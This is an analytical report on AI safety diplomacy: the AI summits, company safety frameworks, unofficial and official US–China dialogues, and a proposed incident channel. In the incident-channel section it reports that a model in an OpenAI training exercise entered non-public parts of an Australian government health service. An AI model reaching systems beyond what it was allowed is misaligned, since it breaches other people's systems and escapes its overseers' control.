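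Independent reviewers gave the documents poor marks. In 2025 SaferAI, a French non-profit organisation, assessed all twelve against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave them scores from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every point would have scored 52%, so much of the shortfall was common to the whole industry. Hardly any company said in numbers how much risk it would tolerate, or which abilities would make it pause development. That summer the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter rules, graded companies' safety more broadly. Its highest overall grade was a C+, for Anthropic, and no company got higher than a D for its plans to keep control of very advanced AI.

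These scores mostly measure what companies have written. A firm could write an excellent framework and ignore it, or take sensible precautions that it never describes. There is some evidence that frameworks affect decisions. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached a threshold for helping with weapons. But Anthropic's framework dates from 2023, before the Seoul summit, so that decision can't be credited to the summit.

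The promises companies made in Seoul were at least clear enough for outsiders to allege a breach. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but published details of its safety tests only weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, while Google maintained that it was honouring them. Nobody had the authority to settle the dispute, because the commitments were unenforceable and the Paris summit, the natural place to review them, had not done so.

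Companies can also rewrite their frameworks. In February 2026, according to Time magazine, Anthropic dropped its promise not to train a model unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. The company argued that stopping would help nobody if its competitors carried on. A voluntary promise is weakest when keeping it would make a company fall behind its competitors.

Legislators have since made parts of the arrangement harder to abandon. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI builds on the summit commitments, according to Velasco and colleagues. A California law signed in September 2025 requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it. Lawmakers might have thought of this without a summit, but a dozen companies had already written such frameworks, which made it hard to argue that the requirement was impractical.

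### A scientific report without recommendations

At Bletchley the governments also commissioned what became the International AI Safety Report, and Sunak's government asked Bengio to chair it. An interim version appeared just before the Seoul summit. The first full edition, to which about 100 experts contributed, followed in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit. A second edition appeared in February 2026, in time for New Delhi. Shorter updates came out between the two editions because the evidence was going out of date within months.

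Thirty countries, including China and the United States, nominated members of an advisory panel for the 2025 edition, as did the EU, the United Nations and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Panel members commented on drafts, but the independent experts who wrote the report had the final say over its content. By contrast, government delegates approve the summary for policymakers in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's reports line by line. A government can therefore support the AI report without agreeing to every sentence, and has less power to weaken findings it dislikes.

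Where experts disagree, the International AI Safety Report sets out the competing views and the evidence for each, without averaging them or taking a vote. The 2025 edition reports that some experts consider loss of control implausible, some consider it likely, and others think it fairly unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention. It then explains that loss of control would require AI systems to acquire certain abilities and to use them against human control, so readers can see which of these conditions a sceptic doubts.

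The report makes no policy recommendations because its mandate was to give governments a common account of the evidence, and those governments want different policies. A government that opposes new regulation can accept a finding that AI helps attackers discover software flaws, but it could hardly endorse a recommendation to license developers. The report does describe an "evidence dilemma", which it leaves governments to resolve. If they act before the evidence is clear, their measures may prove useless or harmful, and if they wait, the danger may arrive before they are ready.

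Because the report makes no recommendations, it is easy to support but also easy to ignore. It came out less than two weeks before the Paris summit, but the organisers gave it little prominence, and Tegmark complained that the summit did not address the security concerns it raised. The report also lost a supporter when the United States, which had backed the 2025 edition, declined to back the next one. Still, it has continued through several changes of host and agenda, and it gives officials who disagree about what to do a shared description of the technology to start from.

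### How the series scores

The summits did best when a named group promised something specific by a set date.

| Outcome | The four summits |
|---|---|
| Understanding of the other side | Some: nominees of rival governments worked on one account of the science, including its disputes |
| Change of belief | Not measured |
| Joint text | Declarations at all four, but only those from Bletchley and New Delhi had both American and Chinese signatures |
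| Commitment by a named party | Good: 20 companies promised safety frameworks, and most of the governments' own promises were vague |
| Changed conduct | Nine companies published their first frameworks, and some governments began testing models before release |

Velasco and colleagues credit the summits with strengthening companies' safety teams. This is plausible, because an employee who wants more testing can point to a promise the chief executive made in front of ministers. But Velasco and colleagues had help from people who organised the summits, and one of the main authors, Henry de Zoete, advised Sunak on AI. No public evidence shows that a company has held back a model because of a promise it made at a summit.

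### The Paris Call and the road to Geneva

On 9 November 2026 Macron hosted another meeting on AI, outside the summit series, with about 50 participants, most of them on video. Six governments signed the resulting Paris Call for AI Safety and Security: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part but did not sign, and China, Google and Meta did not sign either, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*.

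The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies as signatories. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain but left out one company, Sakana AI. The British Prime Minister's Office did not mention signing anything in its account of the meeting. According to the Canadian version, the text remains open to new endorsements, so the list may have grown since. In the French and Dutch versions, the signatories call for urgent results on "verification", a word missing from the Canadian one.

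The signatories returned to the concerns of Bletchley and listed cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control as priorities. Developers committed to having ways to shut down their models, even during training and internal use. Covering internal use matters because companies increasingly use their strongest models before outsiders can test them. Developers also promised to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers, and both groups agreed to share information about serious incidents.

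CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the Call is too weak. It sets no common limits on risk and no deadlines, and it lets companies decide when outside testing is appropriate. On incidents, the signatories agreed only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Outsiders will not be able to check most of the Paris Call as they could the Seoul commitments, which were just as voluntary but set a deadline for companies to publish their frameworks.

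Switzerland will host the fifth summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss communications office, BAKOM, describes the summit's two priorities as using AI for prosperity and encouraging its trustworthy, responsible and safe use. The government has put Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, in charge. It expects to spend about six million francs and has ruled out any influence for sponsors, according to La Télé's *Sommet sur l'IA 2027 à Genève* (2026). Gerhard Andrey, a Swiss member of parliament, argued in *Der Genfer KI-Gipfel muss Resultate bringen* (2026) that the meeting must produce more than a nice group photo. The United Arab Emirates will host in 2028.

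Britain is trying a different forum, the G20 group of large economies. It takes over the group's presidency in 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, sets out four aims, including human control over AI and independent checks on how developers manage risks. The AI Security Institute is to publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The United States and China both belong to the G20, so a compact could bring in the two most notable absentees from the Paris Call. But the group works by consensus, so either country could block the text or insist on a weaker one.

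## Unofficial US–China dialogues on AI

Since October 2019, American and Chinese experts have met about twice a year to discuss how AI could lead their countries into a war that neither wants. The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) organise the talks. Unlike the AI summits, these meetings deal mainly with military AI and rarely end in a public text. Concordia AI counts 12 unofficial dialogues on AI safety between China and the West, according to Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who now works on the subject.

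### Fourteen rounds since 2019

The dialogue grew out of a security forum that Tsinghua held in July 2019. After a session on AI, visitors from Brookings asked Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who later signed several IDAIS statements, whether the two institutions could hold their own talks. Xiao Qian, deputy director of CISS, gave this account in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), the record of a public webinar. Fu and John Allen, a retired American general who was then president of Brookings, led the first three rounds, according to the South China Morning Post.

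Chris Meserole, who helped set up the talks, said at the webinar that people in both capitals were speaking of an AI "arms race" while the two countries hardly communicated about it. The organisers limited the dialogue to the US and China because they thought rules on nuclear weapons had first emerged between the superpowers and then spread.

Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official under President Biden, has led the American team in recent years. CISS draws on nearly 30 Chinese experts, who hold their own meetings between rounds. More than 40 people attended the fourteenth round, in Munich in February 2026 (CISS 2026). The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation have funded the talks, with some help from Founders Pledge.

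The teams meet in third countries and moved online during the pandemic. Xiao and Zhu write in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* (2024) that the organisers invite official observers and send summary reports to government departments, so the dialogue is close to Track 1.5.

### Memos, war games and two glossaries

Before the early rounds, each side wrote memos explaining how it understood a topic. Meserole thought the memos on how AI systems fail were the most useful. If American planners believe that the Chinese military does not know how unreliable AI can be and will deploy it without safeguards, they have a reason to skip safeguards themselves to avoid falling behind. A memo in which Chinese experts describe the same failures weakens that reason but does not remove it, because those experts do not decide what the Chinese military deploys.

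Jacquelyn Schneider, a specialist in war games at the Hoover Institution, designed many of the exercises. She began with short hypothetical cases and later, when the teams met in person, had Americans and Chinese play on the same side. In a typical game, an AI system makes a mistake during a conventional conflict and the players try to stop the fighting from escalating. Schneider wrote the cases so that nobody could tell which country had caused the accident. The two sides also took turns proposing scenarios, and their choices showed what each feared most. In Dubai in November 2025, the teams ran exercises on threats from non-state groups and on AI systems that behave inconsistently, according to CISS's report on the thirteenth round (2025).

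The dialogue's best-known product is a pair of glossaries. Xiao said the teams were encouraged by the joint glossary of nuclear terms that five nuclear powers had published in 2022 after ten years of difficult talks. Brookings and CISS had an easier task, since each team published its own definitions. The American team drew on government documents where it could. Xiao and Zhu wrote in April 2024 of "consensus on 25 terms", but Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, from the same month, explains that the teams were comparing definitions and not looking for a shared one, so the consensus was probably about what each side meant. They still disagreed about how to tell autonomy from intelligence.

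Such differences could matter a great deal in an agreement. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, even if the operator can override it. If a government used the word only for weapons that nobody could override, a ban on autonomous weapons would, in its view, cover far fewer of them. The same glossary defines "existential risk" as the risk of an event that permanently harms at least 20% of the world's population or immediately makes half of its infrastructure or livable environment unusable. Americans also differ among themselves on this term, since the Forecasting Research Institute's debaters used a much stricter definition that would exclude most such disasters.

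The work has been slow. At the twelfth round, in February 2025, the teams proposed 20 terms about AI risk and defined nine of them, according to CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). The American team added another term in January 2026, and a month later the two sides were still clarifying what they meant by "loss of control".

The participants also disagreed about artificial general intelligence (AGI). Ryan Hass, who directs the China centre at Brookings, said in January 2025 that the Chinese team seemed more sceptical that it would arrive soon, or at all. Dong Ting of CISS suggested that this was partly because Chinese thinkers tend to see intelligence as something built up endlessly through experience, and partly because Chinese start-ups have to make money quickly and so concentrate on practical uses. Xiao added that Chinese experts argue fiercely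 among themselves about AGI. In Schneider's view, leaders' beliefs about AI matter more than whether those beliefs are right, because a leader who thinks a machine has general intelligence may let it make decisions about war.

Members of both teams have also published together, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*. Each author wrote a separate part, so the proposals are individual and not an agreed list. Melanie Sisson of Brookings divides a military crisis involving AI into four phases, from the initial failure or decision to the other side's response. She describes several ways the two governments could choose which causes of a crisis to tackle first, such as by risk or by how soon a technology will be ready for use, and finds no reason to trust one more than the others. Kahl, replying to her, proposes that the two militaries notify each other of exercises with drone swarms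 and pledge not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command systems. Sun Chenghao of CISS warns that "human control" often amounts to a person formally approving what the machine has chosen.

### Why the talks continued

R. David Edelman, a former American official who takes part in the dialogue, describes its context as one "not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest". In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), he and Hass write that both countries want to avoid an unintended war and the use of AI by terrorists or criminals for biological or cyber attacks. Each government can want to hear how the other would interpret an accident even if it doesn't believe the other's promises.

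Chinese participants speak of trust more often. Xiao told the webinar that the experts had built trust among themselves, and in her reply to Sisson she calls rebuilding basic trust between the countries "the only viable path forward". By September 2026 her emphasis had changed, and *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao 2026) argues for practical cooperation alongside competition. The two accounts are compatible if the trust is personal, since experts who have shared meals for seven years may trust one another even though their governments do not.

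Shared interests kept the teams meeting, but Xiao admitted that tension between the two countries had limited their progress and that each new round of sanctions made the talks harder. Hass describes the progress as jagged, with several fruitless meetings followed by a sudden advance.

### A three-way format in Thailand

In May 2024 another group met in Thailand to finish a set of standards for testing military AI. INHR, a non-profit organisation with a branch in Geneva, and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, host this series of meetings. American and Chinese teams take part, along with an international delegation with members from countries such as India, Russia, France and Norway.

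One of its exercises showed why general principles were not enough. In the scenario, a weapon from "Green-Land" hit an aircraft from "Blue-Land" and killed the pilot. The players responsible tried to prove that an algorithm had made a mistake, but found that nobody would believe them unless they had documented their safety testing beforehand. A former senior American official told DefenseScoop that this was "a big eye-opener for the Chinese", who had expected to discuss broad principles.

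The talks were not always friendly. During a discussion of acceptable error rates, a Chinese official suggested a 75% safety level. When the Americans asked whether he would accept a 25% risk of an accident, he replied, perhaps jokingly, that the result might be one dead American.

The group completed its standards that December, after nearly two years of work. CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) summarises 22 of them. Under these standards, for example, testers should use conditions as close as possible to real operations and keep testing after a system enters service. Before the Thailand meeting, the former official had hoped for standards on investigating accidents, so that countries would fix faulty weapons before returning them to service. The final paper recommends only that governments and international agencies consider establishing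 such standards.

A working group then turned to AI and biology. INHR/CNAS's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* contains 20 proposals, including screening of DNA orders and national contact points for safety and security issues. Fifteen organisations endorsed them, including biosafety centres at Tianjin University and Johns Hopkins University. CNAS did not, because it never endorses such texts as an institution.

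The series has therefore produced more agreed text than the Brookings talks, which have gone further in explaining disagreements. Other channels also aim for documents. According to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2025), former officials and experts ended a round of talks on the digital economy in October 2025 with a consensus agreement that made recommendations to both governments. Some channels include government officials. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) reports that Chinese government agencies joined a meeting in Beijing in August 2026, with the Asia Society among the American participants.

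### How the talks might reach policy

Founders Pledge describes seven overlapping ways in which unofficial talks might affect governments. The evidence is better for some than for others.

The most direct way for these dialogues to influence policy is for participants to brief officials, which clearly happens. The American team met Pentagon officials before going to Thailand and planned to meet them again afterwards. It is much harder to show that a briefing changed a decision. Kahl said with pride that the Brookings and Tsinghua teams had agreed on human control over nuclear launches before Biden and Xi endorsed the principle in November 2024, but both governments may have had their own reasons for endorsing it.

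Founders Pledge thinks its strongest argument is that dialogues can raise neglected dangers with several governments at once, partly because foreign donors have few other ways to influence Chinese policy. It adds that if one team keeps bringing research on a danger, the other may start its own research to avoid embarrassment. The growth of CISS's network of experts fits this idea, though public interest in AI would probably have encouraged that growth anyway.

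Participants may also enter government later. In the best-known example, the Harvard psychologist Herbert Kelman ran private workshops for influential Israelis and Palestinians in the 1970s and 1980s. Many of them became official negotiators, and observers credit the workshops with preparing the Oslo Accords. But governments may have picked these people because they were already willing to negotiate. The evidence from AI dialogues is even weaker, because Kahl, Hass and Edelman had all left government before joining the Brookings talks.

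Finally, unofficial dialogue can continue when governments stop talking. This claim has the best support. The first official US–China dialogue on AI took place in May 2024, and according to Xiao the governments then went more than two years without another. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams kept meeting, holding their ninth round in February 2024 and their fourteenth in February 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026) reported that nuclear security experts also met near Beijing in July 2026, although official cooperation in their field had broken down. Unofficial dialogue is useful only if somebody in government listens to the people involved, as American commanders apparently did during the South China Sea scare of 2020.

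No independent evaluation of either AI dialogue appears to exist. Dalia Dassa Kaye, who studied unofficial talks in the Middle East, concluded that their main effect was to create a network of influential people more open to cooperation. That is a real result, but it falls short of a change in policy.

The case for funding the talks therefore rests largely on their low cost. Founders Pledge puts the usual cost at $100,000 to $300,000 a session, so fourteen rounds would cost $1.4 million to $4.2 million. The money would be well spent if the talks helped even slightly to prevent a war, but the same could be said of many projects that achieve nothing.

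### Reasons for doubt

Nearly all the evidence comes from people with a stake in the talks. Brookings and CISS describe their own dialogue, and Founders Pledge has funded that dialogue and the INHR series. The charity warns that self-promotion makes claims about unofficial diplomacy hard to assess. The accounts may still be accurate, but organisers have little reason to publicise a round that achieved nothing.

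Chinese participants may also have less freedom to disagree with their government. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Xiao stays close to the official line, writing that Beijing has repeatedly shown itself open to dialogue and that Washington needs "a shift in mindset". Sun is more candid in the same collection, calling a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and saying both countries should consider AI's possible benefits there.

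The exchange of information is also uneven. Schneider said in January 2025 that the United States had published policies on military AI, while the American team was still waiting for comparable Chinese documents. One person told Founders Pledge that some dialogues are "stacked with collectors" from Chinese intelligence. The former official who went to Thailand did not mind, since a report through intelligence channels would carry the American message to Beijing faster. This helps when Americans want to reassure Beijing, but an American who speaks carelessly may give away more than intended.

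Access to the American government depends on who is in office. Kahl served under Biden, and Hass and Edelman under Obama, so a Republican administration may see them as opponents. Founders Pledge thinks some dialogues lean slightly to the left and recommends inviting more conservatives. Dialogues that rely on government money also risk losing it. A long-running US–China dialogue on nuclear weapons stalled after the Trump administration withdrew its funding in 2019, according to The Express Tribune.

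| Outcome | Brookings–Tsinghua | INHR and CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the other side | Good: each team published its definitions for the other to examine | Good: the teams worked through definitions and accident scenarios |
| Change of belief | Reported by participants, never measured | One American's account of Chinese experts accepting the need for detail |
| Joint text | Parallel glossaries and a paper with separate replies | 22 testing practices and 20 recommendations on biology |
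| Commitment by a named party | None | None |
| Changed conduct | No public evidence | No public evidence that a military adopted the practices |

### Which topics could governments take up?

Shortly before the Trump–Xi summit planned for September 2026, Kimmel published a survey in the newsletter ChinaTalk on which AI topics would suit official talks. He asked seven former American officials who had taken part in official dialogues with China under Obama, Trump or Biden, and six people who worked on AI safety or unofficial dialogues. They scored twelve topics from 1 to 5 for their value in reducing serious risks and for the feasibility of meaningful progress between the governments. Some of the topics came from *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Clare and colleagues, 2025).

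Both groups broadly agreed that the topics were valuable, but they differed on feasibility. The former officials rated only two topics above 50%, which presumably means above the middle of the scale. These were nuclear risk, on which the governments had already reached some agreement, and using new AI models to repair weaknesses in open-source software. The second group was more optimistic about nearly every topic.

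The most likely explanation is that the two questions draw on different experience. Judging value requires knowing how dangerous AI might be, while having watched the two governments negotiate helps in judging feasibility. The former officials had seen talks fail for reasons unrelated to the topic under discussion. China suspended several dialogues after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022. During the spy balloon incident of 2023, the Chinese military did not put through the American defence secretary's call on a crisis line. People in unofficial talks have seen those talks continue through the same crises, perhaps because no participant could commit a government to anything.

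The veterans may be too gloomy if shared fear of AI makes it different from earlier subjects. Those in the dialogues may be too hopeful, since people who doubt the value of dialogue are unlikely to spend years in one. The poll is also so small that if one of the seven officials had scored a topic two points higher, the group's average would have risen by almost 0.3. Kimmel found the poll's participants through his own contacts and their referrals, and since the veterans were all American, their scores are weak evidence of what Beijing would consider feasible.

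When Kimmel combined value and feasibility, four topics ranked highest: AI that helps people make chemical, biological, nuclear or similar weapons; biosecurity controls on models; dangers from non-state groups; and nuclear risk. Software repair was not among them, although the veterans thought it feasible. Three of the four top topics involve threats from outside both governments, much like the requests in the London declaration. A joint statement by American and Chinese arms control groups, published by NTI (2026), also put preventing the misuse of biology by non-state actors first.

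Kimmel suggests starting with a working group for undemanding exchanges of information and moving on to closer cooperation later. A Tsinghua scholar quoted by AI Safety in China calls a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic and would instead begin with narrow subjects such as safety testing and ways to communicate about AI incidents.

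## Official US–China talks on AI

The American and Chinese governments have held two known rounds of official talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024 and in New York in September 2026. So far, both have publicly confirmed two substantive promises: to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and to open a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Outsiders cannot check the nuclear promise, and as of mid-November 2026 the channel still seemed to be only a plan.

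### One day in Geneva

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed at their California summit in November 2023 that their governments would discuss AI. Their delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Officials from the White House and the State Department led the American side, and the head of the Foreign Ministry's North American department the Chinese side. The Americans said beforehand that they expected no joint statement and would not negotiate over export controls.

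Afterwards each government published its own account. The Americans said they had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry and wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for AI governance. The two delegations did not meet again before Biden left office in January 2025.

### Human control over nuclear weapons

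Biden and Xi made more progress when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. They affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. The United States, Britain and France had adopted similar policies in 2022, and in May 2024 an American official publicly urged China and Russia to do the same. Experts from Brookings and Tsinghua had also agreed on the principle in unofficial talks.

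Neither president gave up anything he wanted by making the statement, since no leader wants to let a machine start a nuclear war. The statement could still slightly reassure a government that suspects its rival of automating retaliation.

The promise Biden and Xi made in Lima covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, whereas American policy covers every action critical to "informing and executing" the president's decision. If an AI early-warning system wrongly reported incoming missiles and a president had ten minutes to respond, a human would still decide, as promised, but with little to go on except the system's report. The two leaders also did not define human control or offer any way to check it.

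### From Beijing to New York

The next agreement came during President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. A Chinese spokesperson announced that the two presidents had agreed to hold intergovernmental talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House made no formal announcement at first, but Trump and his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, more or less confirmed the plan in remarks collected in Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. In July, Reuters reported that Bessent would lead the American delegation at talks in September, according to Quartz (2026).

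Those talks took place in New York on 20 September, four days before Xi was due at the White House. They were part of the eighth round of trade negotiations. China's Commerce Ministry called them the "first dialogue" on AI under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Bessent concentrated on creating the incident channel.

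Attaching AI to the trade talks helps keep the dialogue going, because trade negotiators meet often and both presidents care about the results. The Geneva talks had no such routine. But the arrangement also ties discussion of AI safety to disputes over tariffs, minerals and chips. The current trade deal runs only until 10 January 2027, and if it collapses, the AI dialogue may end too. Trade officials will also need help from people who know how to test AI models.

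### Two accounts of the September agreement

Xi's state visit ended on 25 September, and each government then published a list of results. The White House published *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's State Council published the Chinese list. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both lists. Each passage is three sentences long, and the two differ by only a few words.

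| | White House | State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The countries "established" it | They agreed on its "establishment" |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "By" November 2026 | "In" November 2026 |
| Incidents | A channel for SI incidents, still to be established | A channel for AI incidents, still to be established |

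"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use it, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese government used "AI" in its own text. For now the difference is probably only branding, but it could become a problem if the two sides ever write rules for the channel. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, so rules that use the term might not cover an incident caused by a faulty algorithm in a patrol drone.

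The two governments differ more in what they have said about the agenda. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command", according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Chinese government's public summary listed neither topic. It has said more about the forum for dialogue. Two days after the summit results were published, a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry whether talks with Washington would be enough to govern AI worldwide. The spokesperson replied that China was willing to continue them but wanted the United Nations to be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

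Neither government promised to slow down, limit what it builds or let the other check anything. Trump said at the time of the September summit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Neither AI passage mentions chips, although they were China's main grievance in Geneva.

The two governments also kept military matters separate from AI. In September their armed forces agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), which described this as an addition to the eight agreed results. An accident with a military AI system could therefore fall under the AI channel, the military memorandum or both, and the officials on duty would need to know which beforehand.

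### The exchange due in November

It is uncertain whether the November exchange took place. As of 17 November, the governments had still not announced a date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Trump and Xi met two days later in Shenzhen while attending a summit of Pacific economies. As of early December, there was no known public record of a separate session on AI.

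The governments may have counted the presidents' conversation as the exchange. Bessent had said beforehand that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the new dialogue. Xi told Trump that the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Xinhua mentioned neither the dialogue nor the incident channel. The presidents had many other matters to discuss and could hardly have compared testing methods, so if theirs was the only exchange, specialists still have most of the promised work to do.

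According to the Russian news agency RIA Novosti, Trump said the next day that he and Xi had agreed to work out joint safety measures for AI. At the same summit, he had rejected global regulation of AI. The two positions are compatible, since a president can accept an arrangement with one rival while refusing global rules, but they leave little room for the United Nations process that China prefers.

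On 20 November, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He also said in the interview that no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved.

These are very different promises. Many warships carry guns that can detect and shoot down incoming missiles automatically, because a sailor would be too slow. A rule about "any" military decision would seem to forbid firing them automatically, and neither the US nor the Chinese navy is likely to accept that. A rule about "major" operations would allow it, and would forbid only something that hardly any government would do anyway. The most useful rule would probably lie between the two and cover, for example, a drone swarm that chooses to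 fire on a crewed ship.

Both governments' accounts included the Lima promise on nuclear weapons, but Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting includes only Xi's general remark about human control. The Chinese government may well accept Bessent's version. But *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that over a week later neither side had explained how the agreement would work. If the arrangement only requires each government to restrain its own forces, either could begin without the other's signature.

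The two countries kept competing throughout the talks. Three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips through data centres abroad, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026). Bessent argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Chinese officials may reasonably wonder whether Washington would treat a warning about a Chinese model as a shared problem or as grounds for further restrictions.

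### How an incident channel would have to work

The channel might help keep AI accidents from being mistaken for hostile acts. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise at OpenAI, a model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Australia is an American ally, but if the model had entered a Chinese ministry's network, Chinese defenders would have seen an intrusion from American computers and might well have taken it for espionage or preparation for an attack.

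For a warning to help, the company would usually have to notice the problem itself, since neither government watches every training run, and then tell its government quickly. The California law that made safety frameworks compulsory also requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but usually gives them 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The Chinese defenders might find the intruder much sooner, and an American warning that came afterwards would look like an excuse.

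American officials would next have to decide whether the incident was serious enough to report. They might not yet know whether the model had acted by itself, an employee had misused it or a criminal had stolen it. The warning might come too late if they waited to be sure, but reporting every suspicion would give away information about American models and security, and Chinese officials might stop paying attention.

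Someone with authority would then approve the message. This person would need to be available at night and able to overrule a company that feared for its reputation or an intelligence agency that wanted to keep the incident secret. The message would have to be useful to the defenders, so it might include when the incident began, the addresses of the computers involved, what the model was trying to do and how to stop it. The recipients would also need proof that the message was genuine, because AI can now imitate an official's voice.

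Finally, the Chinese side would have to reply. At a minimum, the duty officer would acknowledge the message and pass it to people able to check it against their own network records. In a fuller reply, the Chinese side would report what it had found and ask for any information it still needed, while both sides agreed not to retaliate before investigating. Without a reply, the Americans could not tell whether Beijing had read or believed the warning.

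The governments had published almost none of this by mid-November. EconoTimes noted that they had not said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents each side must report or what anyone should do after a warning. Christopher LaRoche, whose *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article EconoTimes cites, argues that without shared criteria a technical failure could still look like an attack. The governments may have settled some of these details in private, and they have good reason not to publish all of them, since an attacker who knew a reporting threshold could keep the damage below it.

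The timetable suggests that the United States and China had made little progress on the channel. Both announced in late September that they had agreed to create it, but a week later *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) still described it as something Washington was about to suggest. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that Bessent said on 10 November that the two countries "are establishing" it.

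The channel would probably work best for attacks by criminals, because neither government would have to admit a fault, and less well for accidents at companies. The hardest case would be an AI system that one government had secretly planted in the other's networks and could no longer control. Reporting it would mean admitting to the operation, yet a mistaken response could do the most harm in this case.

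### Hotlines that nobody answered

Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", which was actually a teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow. The two governments set it up in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, when American officials had needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from Khrushchev. The governments chose text because it gave the recipients time to translate and think. Operators exchanged test messages every hour.

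In June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*. President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet leadership that American aircraft were flying towards the area only to investigate. An AI channel would serve a similar purpose, letting one side explain an alarming event before the other draws its own conclusion.

In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union supplemented their hotline with an agreement to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear detonation and a risk of war. The country that owned the weapon also had to make every effort to render it harmless. In 1987 they added permanent centres, staffed day and night, which mostly handled routine notices about missile tests and inspections. These notices kept the staff in practice and made unusual messages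 easier to recognise.

The United States and China set up a hotline between their presidents in 1998. A year later, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, by mistake according to Washington, and President Jiang Zemin did not take President Clinton's call for several days. When an American surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001, American diplomats again struggled for hours to reach anyone with authority. The two defence ministries opened a telephone link in 2008, but it did not help during the balloon incident of 2023. Kurt Campbell, then a senior White House official, said in 2021 that the hotline had on a couple of occasions rung for hours in an empty room.

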